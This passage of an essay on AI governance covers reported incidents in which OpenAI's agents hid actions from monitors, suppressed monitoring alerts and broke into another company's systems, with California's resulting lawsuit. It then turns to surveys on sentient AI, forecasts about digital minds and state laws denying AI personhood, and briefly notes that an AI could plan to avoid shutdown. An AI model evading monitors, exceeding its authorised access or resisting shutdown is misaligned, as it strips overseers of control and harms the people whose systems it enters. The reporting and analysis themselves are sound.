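Supervision may also get harder as models improve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the reviewers had not verified this. In October the company disclosed that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California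 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can suppress alerts, the hundredfold improvement OpenAI measured may not last.

Governments have mostly used existing laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and wants a court to order changes. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the case at the time of reporting.

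The old law fits awkwardly, as its penalties show. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and says the company has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. Counting 80 incidents once against each entity would bring the penalties to $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The state may count violations differently, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more.

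Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing laws may not make clear who is legally responsible when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions. The main American law against hacking dates from the 1980s and was written with human intruders in mind. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares an agent to a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites someone. By this comparison, victims could sue the agent's owner, though it may be harder to tell who has been harmed than with a dog bite.

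OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them may not have known about it before. According to California's complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. In October the US government set up an AI task force, which has since discussed how to get AI developers, banks and energy companies to report incidents. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, a Turkish report based on Reuters, says that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to produce a report. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took about three days to go from their first messages to an attack on another company.

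## Surveys and laws on admitting artificial minds to society

California's lawsuit treats AI as a product that its maker failed to control. Claim A, that a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate, depends on people accepting such a mind as a colleague or neighbour. Nobody has met one, but researchers have asked Americans how they would feel about artificial minds in society, and several states have passed laws on the subject. The response is mostly unwelcoming, though few of the questions or laws were written with brain emulations in mind.

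### American opinion

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies whose interests people care about, has surveyed US adults about "robots/AIs" since 2021. In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, "sentient" means capable of good and bad experiences. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but 38% supported legal rights for them.

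Respondents favour treating sentient AI considerately, but most would prefer that nobody made it. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The 2024 survey covered 1,099 adults chosen to match the national population. These percentages include people who only "somewhat agree". They leave out anyone with no opinion, so the share of all adults who favour a ban is probably lower.

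AIMS also includes questions about how much moral concern people should show for several kinds of AI, including "exact digital copies of human brains". In 2025 Ladak and Caviola asked whether people would believe that such copies had experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025) report in *Futures with Digital Minds* that participants imagined a future in which all the relevant experts were sure that emulations and other very human-like AIs had subjective experience, and that most still doubted these systems would have much of it. Even if every expert were sure that an emulated clerk had experiences, her neighbours could still think she felt very little. This is some of the most direct evidence against claim A, because people would doubt the clerk even though her range and motives were human.

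People are also wary of superintelligence. In the 2023 AIMS data, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025, and 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable.

AI researchers are more hopeful, but many of them see a serious danger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about such outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower risk cannot be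 more likely than the broader one that includes it. The inconsistency suggests that even specialists have no settled probabilities in mind and that the wording of the question affects their answers.

None of these surveys separates concerns about an AI's range from concerns about its speed, numbers or motives. Someone who wants to ban AI "smarter than humans" might fear a mind with new senses, or one that does office work cheaply and without rest.

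### What specialists expect

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about *digital minds*, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The definition includes brain emulations and does not depend on the range of a system's intelligence. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

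The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that somebody will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI built with machine learning. If they are right about the first digital mind, the first test of public acceptance would involve a mind less like ours than a brain simulation.

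Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI created by 2040 and estimated how fast the population of digital minds would grow. Caviola and Saad measured this growth by *welfare capacity*, the population's total capacity to be benefited or harmed.

| Combined welfare capacity of digital minds | Median time after the first one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year |
| 1 million humans | 2 years |
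| 1 billion humans | 5 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years |

Growing from a thousand to a billion in four years means doubling about every ten weeks, compared with every six months for the emulated clerk's copies in the earlier example. One digital mind might have much more welfare capacity than a person, so total welfare capacity is not a count of minds. A few participants expected growth to take centuries, which raised the average time to reach a billion to 89 years.

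Public opinion would probably change more slowly. The median participant expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe such minds existed, half would want to protect them from harm, and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Participants gave a median probability of 37.5% that the issue would be among the five most contentious in American politics. On these forecasts, digital minds could have a hundred times the welfare capacity of the human population while four in ten citizens still doubted that any existed. This disagreement would make gradual integration very difficult, even if the minds were peaceful.

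Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants had some connection with effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues partly supports their dates. The median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, and among 838 members of the US public it was 30%. But that survey also counted AI systems with much less capacity for welfare than a human, and such systems should be easier to create.

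### State laws against AI personhood

A *legal person* is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. At least four American states have passed laws to exclude AI from this category. Idaho's took effect on 1 July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota passed one in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's became law in April 2026. According to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, it clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

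Other states have come close to passing similar laws. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action on it after 21 April. In June, HPPR reported that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas on AI. Bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were pending that month.

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes furthest. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property, managing a company or bearing liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill is in a House committee, and the full House has not yet voted on it (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). It will lapse when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends on 31 December unless both chambers pass it by then.

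The sponsors are mainly concerned with who gets blamed when AI causes harm. In an Oklahoma Voice report, which Public Radio Tulsa republished in January 2026, Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies using AI in self-driving cars should not be able to blame the technology for a crash. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, also has a religious reason. According to News From The States, he believes that humans are made in the image of God and that a synthetic intelligence, however well developed, is fundamentally different.

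Some of the laws have little to do with AI. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative introduced a bill to deny rights to a list of non-human things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The list came from Utah's law, and legislators in South Carolina and Missouri copied it too. Legislators who vote for one of these bills may mainly be opposing rights for rivers, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would treat a human-like mind.

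### Where the laws draw the line

No legislature seems to have considered a brain emulation, or a culture of living neurons more capable than the ones that play Pong, but the wording of Tennessee's law and Ohio's bill suggests how a court might treat either one.

| Kind of mind | Tennessee's law | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Radically enhanced human | Still a person | Still a person |
| Brain emulation | Excluded as software | Very probably excluded |
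| Living human neurons on a chip | Unclear. The chip is hardware, but the law doesn't mention cells | Unclear |
| Machine superintelligence | Excluded | Excluded |

Ohio's definition covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its output by computational methods. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a legal analysis on LessWrong, quotes a further clause that applies the definition whether or not people call the system AGI or superintelligence. A lawyer for an emulation might argue that it has human thoughts and does not simulate them, but a court would probably still call it a simulation. Neuroscientists would also dispute whether neurons produce output by "computational methods". Falling outside the definition would not help an artificial mind made of neurons much, because even if no law excluded it, a law or a court would still have to recognise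 it as a person.

According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original draft of Tennessee's bill used a different test, defining a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. That definition would have excluded an emulation and probably a dish of human neurons too, since a cell culture is not usually called a member of the species.

In practice, these laws divide minds mainly by substrate. They let the enhanced human keep all her rights however wide her range becomes, but give none to the emulated clerk, even if she is entirely ordinary. This is the opposite of the policy that claims A and B support, and it conflicts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination. Software is easy to copy, which is a practical reason for the division, but the laws' sponsors did not rely on it, and a limit on copying would address the problem more directly.

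None of the laws has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review that legislatures should have to renew them after ten years, or reconsider them if a scientific body reports that the evidence has changed. He contrasts them with Britain's approach to animal sentience, which relies on a standing committee of advisers. This oversimplifies a little, because the British law does list the animals it covers, but ministers can add to the list without a new act of Parliament. A similar arrangement would let a state exclude today's chatbots without deciding the emulated clerk's case decades in advance.

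### Whether to build minds that could claim rights

Joanna Bryson thinks the better solution is not to build such minds. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that robots should be servants that people own, so engineers should avoid making any robot to which people would have obligations. She recommended backing up robots' memories and mass-producing their bodies, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that if a robot were a legal person, its owners could use it to escape liability, and its victims might find that it had no money and could not be punished in any way that mattered to it. Maynard makes much the same argument about self-driving cars.

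Bryson's advice works well for tools. A faithful emulation of the clerk could never be a tool, because she would have the clerk's fears and friendships, so on Bryson's view nobody should make her. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned the same way. Of the 65 who compared a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 with no moratorium, only 8 thought the moratorium would be bad.

Engineers can follow the advice only if they can tell what they are building. Caviola and Saad's participants were divided on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. Every developer would also have to follow the advice, including any that expected to profit from ignoring it.

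Salib and Goldstein's case for private-law rights assumes that Bryson's advice has failed and that AIs already have goals, power, and a reason to fight if the law excludes them. Ohio's bill would bar AIs from owning property or being held liable, both of which their proposal requires. Declaring an AI nonsentient would not remove the danger they describe, because a system that feels nothing can still plan to avoid being shut down.

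The two positions are compatible if they apply at different times. While no such minds exist, not building them is easier than deciding how to live with them. Once they exist and can resist, Bryson's advice comes too late, and a law that leaves them nothing to lose looks dangerous. Legislators could also address blame separately, by letting an AI own property while keeping its developer liable for harm the AI does.

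### Answers about minds nobody has met

Small differences in a question's wording can change how much support a survey finds. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 25% of respondents said sentient AI was impossible. In Ladak and Caviola's survey, 44% thought AI could never have "real feelings". The surveys had different samples, but "real feelings" probably also sounds more human than "sentient".

Survey results also depend on who responds. Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 survey to a second group of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In that group, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the nationally representative group, and the two groups differed on 82% of the questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap.

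Even a representative survey would record only what people say about an imaginary case. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) mentions that an earlier Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that people condemn factory farms but still buy their meat. Support for protecting digital minds might be just as weak if protection made a useful service more expensive.

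Opinions may change once people deal with such minds every day. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies of contact between human groups and found that contact usually went with less prejudice. Miami had also lived with Cuban newcomers for twenty years before the Mariel refugees arrived. But the effect of contact with AI is hard to predict from the surveys. In the AIMS data, people who read and watch more about AI tend to express more moral concern for it, yet the Prolific group, which had more exposure to AI, expressed less. Nearly half of the representative group reported no experience with robots or AIs. Workers who first encounter emulations by losing their jobs to them may not become more tolerant.

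Companies and governments will also influence what people learn from contact with artificial minds. Caviola and Saad's participants thought developers might train digital minds not to claim feelings or ask for rights. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law on chatbots that children use as companions. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that from 1 January these chatbots may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions. The rule makes sense for current chatbots, which could use such claims to manipulate a child. If a later system did have emotions and the rule still applied, children in New York would learn this later than most people.
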